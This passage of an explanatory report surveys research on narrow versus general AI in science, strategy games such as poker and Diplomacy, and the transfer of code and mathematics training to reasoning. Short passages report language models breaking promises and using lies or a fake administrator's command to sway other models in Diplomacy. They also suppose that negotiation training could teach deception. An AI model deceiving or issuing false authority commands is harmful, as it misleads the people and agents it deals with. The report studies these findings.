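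A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is too large to attribute only to the way the work was rated, even if the level is uncertain. But it measures a share of the work, and the share of discoveries made through automation could be smaller. The figures are also not evidence about narrow systems, because both companies use general models.

### Do research jobs need everything?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI (2025) argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a system that could do a scientist's whole job could also do most other jobs. To see whether research consists mostly of abstract reasoning, which AI systems are good at, they examined the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that a system could do only six of these tasks by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most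 important.

The other tasks include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and directing studies of disease. Erdil and Barnett had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar mixture. They conclude that to replace a researcher completely, an AI system would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with people, see long projects through and handle physical equipment. A system that could do all this could also do many less demanding jobs, so they expect AI to take over much of the ordinary workforce before it fully takes over research.

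This description of the job is convincing, but if anything it looks too narrow. The six tasks that they count as abstract reasoning include advising health departments on safety standards and writing grant applications. Neither involves physical work, but to do them a system needs to know a good deal about officials, budgets and what persuades people.

A job can require many abilities without requiring any one system to have them all. A laboratory already divides its work among a technician, a statistician and a head who writes the grants, and it relies on instruments such as microscopes. A robot that prepares tissue samples expands what the laboratory can do without becoming any more intelligent. Several specialised systems might together supply all the required abilities, much as Eric Drexler imagines automated research as a collection of separate services. This argument is weakest for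 the head of the laboratory, who has to know enough about all the parts to see when a microscope result makes the statistician's question pointless.

The reply is stronger for research that needs no laboratory. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so the physical half of the list hardly applies. Full automation is also a demanding standard. METR's review criticises Anthropic's report for overlooking the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research substantially before they automate all of it, and the same possibility limits what follows from Erdil and Barnett's argument. Companies may get much of the value of automated science, and society may face much of the danger, while people still do a tenth of the work.

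Erdil and Barnett think that the parts of research depend on one another, so speeding up some of them mostly leaves scientists waiting for the rest. Better software and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research, but science did not suddenly accelerate. AlphaFold, for example, reduced a step that could take years to a few minutes, and biologists value it highly, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials. It is unclear how far their argument applies to AI research, because nobody has a good measurement of how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

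### Proofs and nanomachines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, divides scientific problems differently. In a 2021 exchange, Richard Ngo predicted that AI systems would become superhuman at many types of scientific research while still being far from general. Yudkowsky replied that he could believe an AI system would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers, before AI became catastrophic, but not that one would design nanomachinery before then. By nanomachinery he meant molecule-sized machines made in factories built by proteins. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and said it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery could change the fate of the world.

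Yudkowsky did not explain the difference there, but it may be that a proof is a finite text that a proof checker can verify step by step without knowing anything about the world. The question has also stayed the same since 1859. A molecular factory has to work in real water, at real temperatures, with thousands of parts that may stick to one another in ways nobody anticipated. Its designer must predict how matter will behave in arrangements that have never existed, so there are no examples to learn from, and a fault in one part may show only when the others are present.

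If Yudkowsky is right, safe narrow systems could do the science that is easy to check but not the science that would most change the world.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a specialised system can solve a hard scientific problem. People once expected that predicting how a protein folds would require a deep understanding of the physics, but a narrow system solved most of the problem by learning from examples. Biochemists have since used other narrow systems to design proteins that do not exist in nature. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for their work on AlphaFold. A team might design a molecular machine with similar tools, using one program to propose parts, another to predict their shapes, and a laboratory to test them.

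This reply shows that specialised systems can solve some physical problems, but it is less convincing about a whole factory. A biochemist can make a newly designed protein and test it within weeks, and each test produces another example, whereas testing a factory means building most of it. Somebody would also have to decide which parts the factory needs and work out why it fails once assembled. Those tasks are more like the ones that the agents of Kirgis and colleagues failed at than like predicting a structure. Yudkowsky may therefore be right about the factory. But usefulness and breadth are less closely linked than his contrast suggests, since protein structures have so far been more useful to medicine than most proofs.

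### Work that suits narrow systems

In science, prediction tasks with a fixed form and many past answers best meet the conditions for specialised systems to succeed. Examples include predicting protein structures and daily weather, finding planets in the light of distant stars, and recognising tumours in scans. Picking out promising antibiotics from a library of chemicals is another, provided that somebody tests the candidates. Proving a theorem that a mathematician has already stated precisely also meets the conditions, because a proof checker can verify each attempt.

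Specialised systems are suited to running experiments to the extent that a laboratory can standardise them. They are suited to interpreting results where the possible explanations are already listed, as when a program identifies which of 40 known mutations a parasite carries. They are least suited to choosing questions, thinking of new explanations, and deciding to abandon a project, because good and bad choices look alike for months or years and each situation is partly new.

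Specialised systems could do more of science if developers had a program that reliably recognised good research. They could use its verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, and so train judgement like any other skill. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used are a possible beginning, since the strictest ones repeatedly rejected papers that deserved rejection. But both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

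People can also extend what specialised systems can do by collecting data, as they did for proteins, but this is slow. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and contributors spent decades adding structures one at a time, for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparable archive for drug resistance in malaria would need many thousands of parasite samples from many countries, each with the parasite's genome, the drug doses that killed it and the patient's outcome. A narrow system trained on that archive might predict resistance very well. But scientists would have to decide that the archive was worth building, and what to record in it, before they knew which measurements would matter.

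## Can a narrow system handle strategy and negotiation?

A good strategist or negotiator has to allow for people who hide what they know and want. Narrow programs have beaten the best human players at several games of hidden information, even though dealing with such people seems to take a broad understanding of them. Negotiation is harder to assess because the best-known program that negotiated with people did so inside a board game.

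### Poker without psychology

Poker players can't see one another's cards, so a good player sometimes has to bluff by betting heavily on a weak hand. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned to bluff without data from human games. It plays no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, at a table of six.

Pluribus started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse every alternative would have done. It added these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each action, and chose actions with higher totals more often. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player loses a point by playing rock against paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so the regret rises by 1 for paper and by 2 for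 scissors. If both players keep adjusting this way, their average play approaches playing each move a third of the time, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and so doesn't need to know the opponent's temperament or state of mind. Even bluffing in poker follows from the mathematics, because a player who bets heavily only on strong hands will win little with them once opponents learn to fold.

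This guarantee does not hold with six players, but the method still worked. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144. During play, Pluribus refined that strategy by searching a few moves ahead. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that, beyond those moves, Pluribus assumed each player would follow one of four strategies: the basic one, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus never adjusted to its opponents' habits. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers developed it with Facebook, reports that it beat 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands.

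Stratego hides far more information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, whereas a hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. It learned by self-play, alongside a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him.

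General intelligence is therefore neither a strict requirement nor a training requirement for strategy within fixed rules. Sokota and colleagues say their methods make practical AI achievable for strategic problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". For poker and Stratego, people can build one by programming the rules of the game.

### When players need one another

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls a majority wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their moves simultaneously. An army can support another player's attack, so players rarely get far without allies, but promises are not binding.

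Self-play alone is not enough for Diplomacy, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Where cooperation matters, a good move depends on what one's allies expect, and copies of a program can settle on conventions that no human shares. Similarly, a driver who had practised only with copies of herself might learn to keep left, which would be dangerous in France. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a program that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without conversation, but it did poorly in games with several people. Programs that learned to negotiate by talking only to each other had also developed language that people couldn't understand, although they still did well at their tasks.

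Diplomacy players therefore need some knowledge of people, but it may be only knowledge of how people play Diplomacy.

### Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy in ordinary English. Its two main parts were a planning module that chose moves and a dialogue model that wrote messages.

The planning module predicted what each player would do. It began with an imitation model, trained on human games, which estimated how likely each action was given the board and the conversation so far. Because pure imitation made unreliable predictions, the module also assumed that players try to do well. For each player *i*, it looked for the set of action probabilities, *π*ᵢ, that made this quantity as large as possible:

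*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected result given what everyone else does, *τ*ᵢ is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* measures how far *π*ᵢ departs from it. With a large *λ*, the predicted player acts like a typical human, and with a small one, the player mostly maximizes their expected result. Cicero then chose its own move as the best reply to these predictions, using a very small *λ*, so its play could depart further from human habits than the play it predicted for others.

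In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered to end its war with England. If England accepted, Cicero estimated an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero estimated about a 90 per cent chance of an attack, so it attacked with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. If England accepted but asked France to leave two territories undefended, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

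The dialogue model started as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on text from the internet. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained it on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games of Diplomacy. This training alone would have produced plausible messages unconnected to any plan, so they labelled each training message with an "intent", meaning the moves the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. The model learned to write messages that fitted a given intent.

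During a game, the planning module supplied the intents. Cicero's own intent was the move it planned to make, and the recipient's was whichever of that player's plausible moves helped Cicero most. If the intent was for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model might write a request for that help. The module replanned whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

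Experts rated unfiltered sample messages from 126 situations. A model trained on the same data, but given neither the board state nor the intents, wrote messages consistent with the plan 76 per cent of the time. A model given both did so 93 per cent of the time.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who did not know they were playing a program. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

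### How much did the talking matter?

A program could win at Diplomacy by negotiating well or by moving its armies well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and asked the people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. They counted it as persuasion if a player then switched to a move someone else had suggested. People persuaded other people in 21.1 per cent of their attempts, and Cicero did so in 10.9 per cent.

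Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres, on average, than people playing the same country did, and this was true for all seven countries.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Copies that could discuss moves finished with about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. These results suggest that most of Cicero's strength came from planning, which in most respects resembles what narrow programs already did in other games. They don't show whether talking helps against people, who may attack a player who never answers.

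Players in the mixed games also knew that some opponents were programs, and by the end they could usually tell which. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often than the human players did. Players' distrust of an opponent they knew was a program may partly explain Cicero's poor record at persuasion.

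Cicero was close to a narrow system, since it could act only within Diplomacy and had learned to write only Diplomacy messages. Its planning module learned from human games and self-play, and only its use of language clearly depended on broad pretraining. The base model had learned English from the internet, and nobody has shown that the game messages alone would have been enough. Negotiating in free conversation may therefore require some broad pretraining, though only a modest amount, since Cicero's base model was tiny by today's standards.

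### General language models at the same table

By 2025 general language models could play Diplomacy without specialised training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had them play the full game from a written description of the board. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Its score was the number of years it survived, up to 25, plus the number of supply centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, about what a model would earn by surviving to the end with 16 centres. The weakest model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4.

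None of these models had been tuned for Diplomacy, so their play is evidence that broad training carries over to a new strategic task. They still played clumsily, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders even though the prompt listed every legal move. The small models also left their armies in place too often. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to tell the models to attack, Devstral-Small's wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. A general model can use advice written in English, but here people had to supply the strategic insight.

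In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy, and told it to win them over in one round of talks. They tried six methods, 20 times each. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best of these and changed the recipients' attitudes more than twice as much. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, so the experiment mostly measured how easily that model can be swayed.

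The models also broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average, according to an AI judge whose verdicts were only moderately consistent. Some promises may have been broken through incompetence, since a model that can't write a valid order to support an ally will break its promise unintentionally. No people took part in these games, and the models date from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's models would do against human players.

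It is also unclear which ways of talking help. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as compliments and apologies, in games between humans. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more territory in that year of the game. The strongest correlation, for discussing specific moves, was only 0.24, and players who are already winning may have more to discuss. The paper also cites a 2024 test of language models on 35 negotiation tasks, in which GPT-4 did well overall but struggled with subjective judgement and with adapting its strategy.

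### A term nobody had listed

Even in Diplomacy, where players may say anything, they can only make agreements about moves on a map of Europe in 1914, and they all know that the others ultimately want supply centres. Outside games, the possible subjects of an agreement and the parties' goals are not fixed.

Suppose a brewery is renegotiating its contract to buy bottles from a glassworks, and both have listed price, quantity and delivery dates as the terms in dispute. The brewery could train a narrow program for this by having it bargain with copies of itself over millions of invented contracts, and the program might haggle very well.

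Then the glassworks offers to take a cent off each bottle if the brewery's lorries bring back empties from the pubs they supply. Old glass melts at a lower temperature than the raw ingredients, so using more of it would cut the furnace's fuel bill.

A cent a bottle comes to €80,000 a year. To find out whether that is enough, someone at the brewery has to ask whether the lorries return empty, whether pub staff will sort glass by colour, and whether carrying waste requires a licence. If the work would cost €50,000, the offer is worth accepting, but it may not be the best one available. If the glassworks would save €200,000, it could afford to take up to 2.5 cents off each bottle. A good negotiator would guess that the saving is large, perhaps because she has read about gas prices, and would ask innocent-sounding questions about the furnace before naming a figure.

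Pluribus could handle some bets it hadn't prepared for. If it had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and an opponent bet $150, it could treat the bet as one of those two or search for a new reply. This worked because bets lie on a single scale and the rules of poker determine what follows from each one. In a negotiation, a proposal to return old bottles doesn't lie between a higher price and an earlier delivery, and no rule determines what it would lead to.

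Cicero had a similar limit. Its intents could express only moves, so it could not plan a question, an explanation or a well-timed disclosure. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, such as a particular tone, but these were harder to label in the training data and harder for the planning module to choose between. Cicero also planned its conversations around the current turn, without modelling how a message might affect a relationship later. That effect would matter to the brewery, which will probably need the glassworks again next year.

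A narrow program can bargain over returned bottles as easily as over price once someone has added them to the list of terms and estimated their value. But noticing that an unlisted term is possible, and working out what it would be worth to each side, takes knowledge that nobody could have specified in advance.

### Too few chief executives

A distinction Richard Ngo drew in 2020 between two approaches to building AI helps to explain this difficulty. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task, as they did for Go. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and applies what it learned to new ones with little or no further training. His example was GPT-2, an early language model trained only to predict text, which did well on several other language tasks. He regarded the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

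Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful. He thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. But he doubted that it would produce a good chief executive. A chief executive's decisions about strategy, hiring and speeches depend on the company's industry, size, culture and competitors, on the government, and on how all of these will change over decades. He thought it virtually impossible to simulate enough of the world to generate large amounts of training data, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from.

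A rough calculation supports him. If 10,000 large companies each recorded 50 major decisions a year for 20 years, they would produce ten million examples. AlphaZero trained on nearly three billion board positions, each with a clear result, but a company's profits five years after a merger also reflect interest rates, luck and many other decisions.

In Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explains this by arguing that a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb. He says that long projects, varied surroundings or scarce data require a system that can infer more from less information.

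This argument is about what training requires. It shows that a system without much experience of a chief executive's job would have to rely on experience from elsewhere, as human executives do, but not that general systems will be good at the job. Ngo allowed that an enormous effort might train a system directly for such a job, but he expected general systems to be able to do it first.

### Simulated companies

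Ngo's argument would fail if developers could simulate companies well enough. They can simulate some of the work. An airline, for example, can simulate how bookings respond to fares, because it has records of millions of bookings and the same situation recurs every day. A program could practise setting fares in that simulation much as Ataraxos practised Stratego.

Simulating the glassworks is harder, because the simulator would have to include the idea of returning old bottles, or something that could think of it. A general language model could play the glassworks' manager, which would let the narrow program practise against thousands of inventive opponents for a few thousand dollars.

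But a program trained this way learns whatever works on the simulated manager, even if it would fail with a real one. If Duffy and colleagues had rewarded a program for winning over Mistral-Small, it would probably have learned to send fake administrator commands, which would only puzzle or annoy a human buyer. The self-play program that failed against human Diplomacy players had the same problem, because it had practised with partners unlike the ones it later met. Better language models would make more realistic opponents, and checking the results against real negotiations would reveal some of the errors.

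Even if this worked, a developer would still have to train a general model to create the narrow one. The narrow program might not be much safer either, because rewarding it for good deals could teach it persuasion and deception, which Bengio and colleagues list as dangerous capabilities.

### Leaving the open part to people

The brewery could also give the program only the part of the negotiation that stays fixed. Suppliers would enter a price, a quantity and delivery dates in an online form, and the program would make counter-offers within limits a manager had set. The form would have a box for other proposals, which would go straight to the manager. The program could then bargain with 200 suppliers in an afternoon without ever having to understand old glass.

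This works well for goods that the brewery buys often and on standard terms, such as cardboard cartons. It is less useful where the best deals come from the box for other proposals, because the manager has to read every proposal, and each answer may change which prices the program should accept. Suppliers may also stop making proposals if a reply takes a week. Merger negotiations consist almost entirely of such proposals, so a narrow program would save the negotiators little time.

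In his interview with Filan, Ngo says the best outcome is for people and AI systems to share the thinking. But he expects AI systems to take over more of it as they improve, and he doubts that developers could prevent this by technical means. He thinks governments or regulators would have to choose to keep part of the work for people. The brewery, for example, could keep its manager in charge of unusual proposals, but it would be competing with firms whose general models answer them within seconds.

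## Does training on code or mathematics improve reasoning in general?

Developers train language models on a lot of code, even models not meant mainly for programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5 per cent of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 per cent for Llama 3. Many developers believe that code teaches a model to reason, and some hope that mathematics does too.

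If they are right, a company that trained a model only to be good at programming might also make it better at legal work or negotiation. Researchers call this transfer, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a model worse at another.

### Code in pretraining

Comparisons of existing models are weak evidence of how training on code affects reasoning, because a model with more code in its data usually also differs from other models in size, training time and much else. In 2024, two teams released experiments in which they trained many small models and varied the code in the training data.

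In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million parameters, the adjustable values in a network. In one set of runs, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaced up to 90 per cent of the ordinary text with code. In the other set, they kept the amount of ordinary text the same for every model and added code to it.

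They then fine-tuned the models to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical formulas that state who did what to what. The test sentences combined familiar pieces in new ways. For example, a phrase like "on the bed" might describe only the thing eaten during training, but the eater in the test. On the hardest sentences in a version of this test with simplified formulas, a linear fit gave a rise in accuracy of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Arithmetic also improved, but when code replaced text, performance peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code.

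Models with more code in their training data did worse at other tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker was implying, and answering factual questions such as how many legs a horse has. They did worse even when all the models were trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

For each task in a large collection called BigBench, Petty and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to the share of code. They then compared the slopes with those from randomly shuffled data. On multiple-choice tasks with the total amount of data held fixed, the average slope did not differ significantly from chance, but the spread of slopes did, and so did the slope of the tasks that gained most. Code made these models better at some tasks and worse at others, with no clear gain on average.

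Aryabumi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and scored them on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Their baseline model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion of text with a little code, scored 8.8 per cent higher on these tests. This is a relative gain, equivalent to raising a score of 50 to about 54. A model trained on half code and half text throughout gained only 3.2 per cent. The best model on factual questions was trained first on equal parts code and text, then mostly on text, and scored 4.1 per cent higher than the text-only model.

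Code quality also mattered. When Aryabumi and colleagues used a small set of artificial programming problems with formally verified solutions, reasoning scores were 9 per cent higher than with code collected from the web.

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Aryabumi and colleagues got their best results by giving the model code early and mostly text afterwards. Petty and colleagues did not try that order, and they point out that factual knowledge declined in the other team's experiments when the share of code grew large. A moderate amount of code at the right stage seems to help some kinds of reasoning, but too much reduces the model's factual knowledge. Both teams used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell, so the best amount of code may well be different for larger models.

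Extra pretraining on mathematical text has similarly mixed effects. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two mathematical models with the models they were built from, after giving both models in each pair the same conversational training. DeepSeekMath improved on six of eight general reasoning tests and Rho-Math on four. Both got worse on WinoGrande, a large collection of puzzles modelled on Winograd schemas.

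### Training on mathematics alone

Most developers do the heaviest training in mathematics and code after pretraining, when the model already knows a great deal. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this later training affects a model's abilities outside mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model that had only been pretrained, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

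Huan and colleagues trained one copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's written reasoning, keeping only the attempts that reached the right answer. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, giving it 16 attempts at each problem and a reward for correct answers, but no examples of reasoning.

They then gave both copies mathematics tests and four other reasoning tests: GPQA (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ACPBench (questions about plans and their consequences) and HeadQA (questions from Spanish exams for healthcare specialists).

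| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Relative gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | +21% |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +35% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | +37% |
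| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | +511% |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | +7% |

The two copies did about equally well on most of the mathematics, but reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 8. The difference was larger on tasks that need little reasoning. On a test of following instructions, such as putting an email's title in a particular kind of bracket, the original model scored 69.2, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0, and the fine-tuned copy scored 42.3.

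Huan and colleagues also looked at 15 more reasoning models, 14 of them from other developers. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained with fine-tuning did worse than the models they came from, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning did better.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which strengthens some of its existing habits and barely changes the rest, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate someone else's writing. When the team asked for a resignation email, they found 14 places where the reinforcement-trained copy's word choice had shifted in the original model's ranking. The fine-tuned copy had 158 such shifts, many of them to words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that suit working through a long math problem.

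### The transferability index

To put a single number on transfer, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the original score, which gives the relative gains in the table's last column. They average these over a group of tests, and then divide the average for the other subject by the average for mathematics:

*TI* = 100 × Δ*R*(other) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

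An index of 100 means scores in the other group rose by the same proportion as mathematics scores. Zero means no transfer on average, and a negative index means the training lowered scores in the other group.

The copy trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 176 per cent on the four mathematics tests and 148 per cent on the four others, which gives an index of about 84 (148 divided by 176). The paper reports an index of 79.6. It also reports an average score of 60.0 for this group, but the mean of the four scores is 51.0.

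A more serious problem is that one test, ACPBench, accounts for most of the result. The original model scored only 10.7 on it, so a rise to 65.4 counts as a 511 per cent gain, while the impressive rise on GPQA counts as 35 per cent. Without ACPBench, the average gain is 26 per cent and the index falls from 84 to 15.

The mathematics scores have the same weakness. The original model did badly on both tests from the AIME, an American competition, so they dominate the denominator. Leaving those out too brings the index back up to 79. One could support almost any claim about how much of the training carried over by choosing which tests to include.

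The index also ranks the two training methods misleadingly. The fine-tuned copy scores 86 on it, slightly above the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning made the model worse at both programming and medicine. Without ACPBench, the fine-tuned copy's index is just below zero. The plain scores are a better guide, and they show that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made this model considerably better at programming and science questions, but only slightly better at medical questions.

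### Five ways to teach mathematics

Zhou and colleagues compared five kinds of mathematical training, including the further pretraining described above. For the other four, they used some existing models and trained some themselves. The table shows the number of general reasoning tests on which each model scored higher than it did before that training.

| Training | Models | General tests improved |
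|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath, Rho-Math | 6 of 8, 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on questions from mathematics, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on short solutions | two of the team's own | 2 of 8 each |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | LIMO, s1.1 | 6 of 6, 5 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | four versions of SimpleRL | 13 of 16 in all |

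The rows are not strictly comparable. The models in the top half were trained from fairly weak 7-billion-parameter models, while LIMO and s1.1 were trained from a strong 32-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues also gave the two groups partly different tests. The stronger starting model may have had more existing ability for training to build on.

Zhou and colleagues did make one comparison that avoids this problem. The model s1.1 had learned from 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical, with long solutions in which the writer tries an idea, checks it and sometimes starts again. They had another AI model shorten these solutions and trained a new version on the same problems with the short solutions. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading, the model scored 65.4 before training on these problems, 73.9 after training with the long solutions and 59.6 after training with the short ones. Training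 with the short solutions also lowered the scores on four of the other five general tests.

The same mathematics problems can improve or damage reasoning elsewhere, depending on how the solutions are written. LIMO was trained on only 817 examples, all of them mathematical, and it improved on all six general tests. Its score on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, rose from 26.4 to 44.5.

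Huan and colleagues' figures for LIMO agree with this result, although their finding that fine-tuning on long solutions does damage seems to contradict it. In their tests, LIMO improved on other kinds of reasoning but got slightly worse on tasks that need no reasoning, such as following simple instructions about layout. Zhou and colleagues did not include such tasks, so they did not see the loss.

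A model fine-tuned on 110,000 programming examples improved markedly on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, but did not improve on every benchmark. Short worked examples in any subject may be a poor way to teach a model skills that transfer to other subjects.

### Law, medicine and money

Most of the tests so far have clear rules and one right answer, much like mathematics, but professional work often lacks both. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, therefore tested whether reinforcement learning on mathematics or code helps with legal, medical and financial questions.

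The study began with 18 models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. On average, these models had gained 2.9 points in the subjects they trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. But the results varied so widely that these averages are a poor guide to how another model would do. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

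The team's own experiment is more informative. They trained three copies of one small model by reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other fields. The copy trained on mathematics also got better at programming, but both it and the copy trained on code got somewhat worse at legal, medical and financial questions.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. In mathematics and code, each step follows from the last by fixed rules. A legal question may depend on which of two conflicting documents deserves more weight, and algebra doesn't give practice in judging that. The explanation fits the small gain that Huan and colleagues found on medical examinations, where a candidate who doesn't know what a drug does can't work it out by reasoning.

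The result may not be a firm limit. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a model that small may have too little legal knowledge for better reasoning to help. It had also already been trained to imitate the long reasoning of a much stronger model, so the easiest improvements may have been gone before the experiment began. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model that had not had this earlier training, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

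Some of the scores also seem unlikely to measure knowledge. PubMedQA consists of medical questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe, so guessing should get about a third right. One model in the wider comparison scored 3.3 per cent before its training in finance and 1.3 per cent after it, presumably because it didn't give its answers in the format the scoring program expected.

### The same problem in code and in English

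Mathematics and law differ in many ways, so a failure to transfer between them could have many causes. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* by posing the same kind of problem in three forms.

Suppose a cook must boil potatoes for 20 minutes and chop onions for 5, then mix them for 3 minutes. With enough helpers, the shortest possible time is 23 minutes, because the onions can be chopped while the potatoes boil. Solving such a problem requires finding which chain of steps that must be done in order takes the most time.

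In the plain-language form, the model reads about the potatoes. In the graph form, it gets a list of numbered steps, with how long each takes and which steps must come before it. In the code form, it gets the data and a short Python program that finds the longest chain, and must work out what the program will return. A model that has really learned the procedure in one form should be able to use it in the others.

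Lin and colleagues trained models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Training on problems written as code or graphs greatly improved performance on problems in that form, but did not reliably improve it on the same problems in plain language. After training on graphs alone, one model responded to plain-language problems by adding up all the times, which would give 28 minutes in the cook's case. Larger models from the same families did not transfer what they learned any more reliably.

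Training on both graphs and plain language helped, but only when the graphs came first. A small model trained on graphs and then on plain language solved 78 per cent of the plain-language problems, compared with 70 per cent for one that spent the same number of training steps on plain language alone. Reversing the order lowered the score to 43 per cent. The model evidently learned something useful from the graphs, but it needed further training before it could apply this to plain-language problems.

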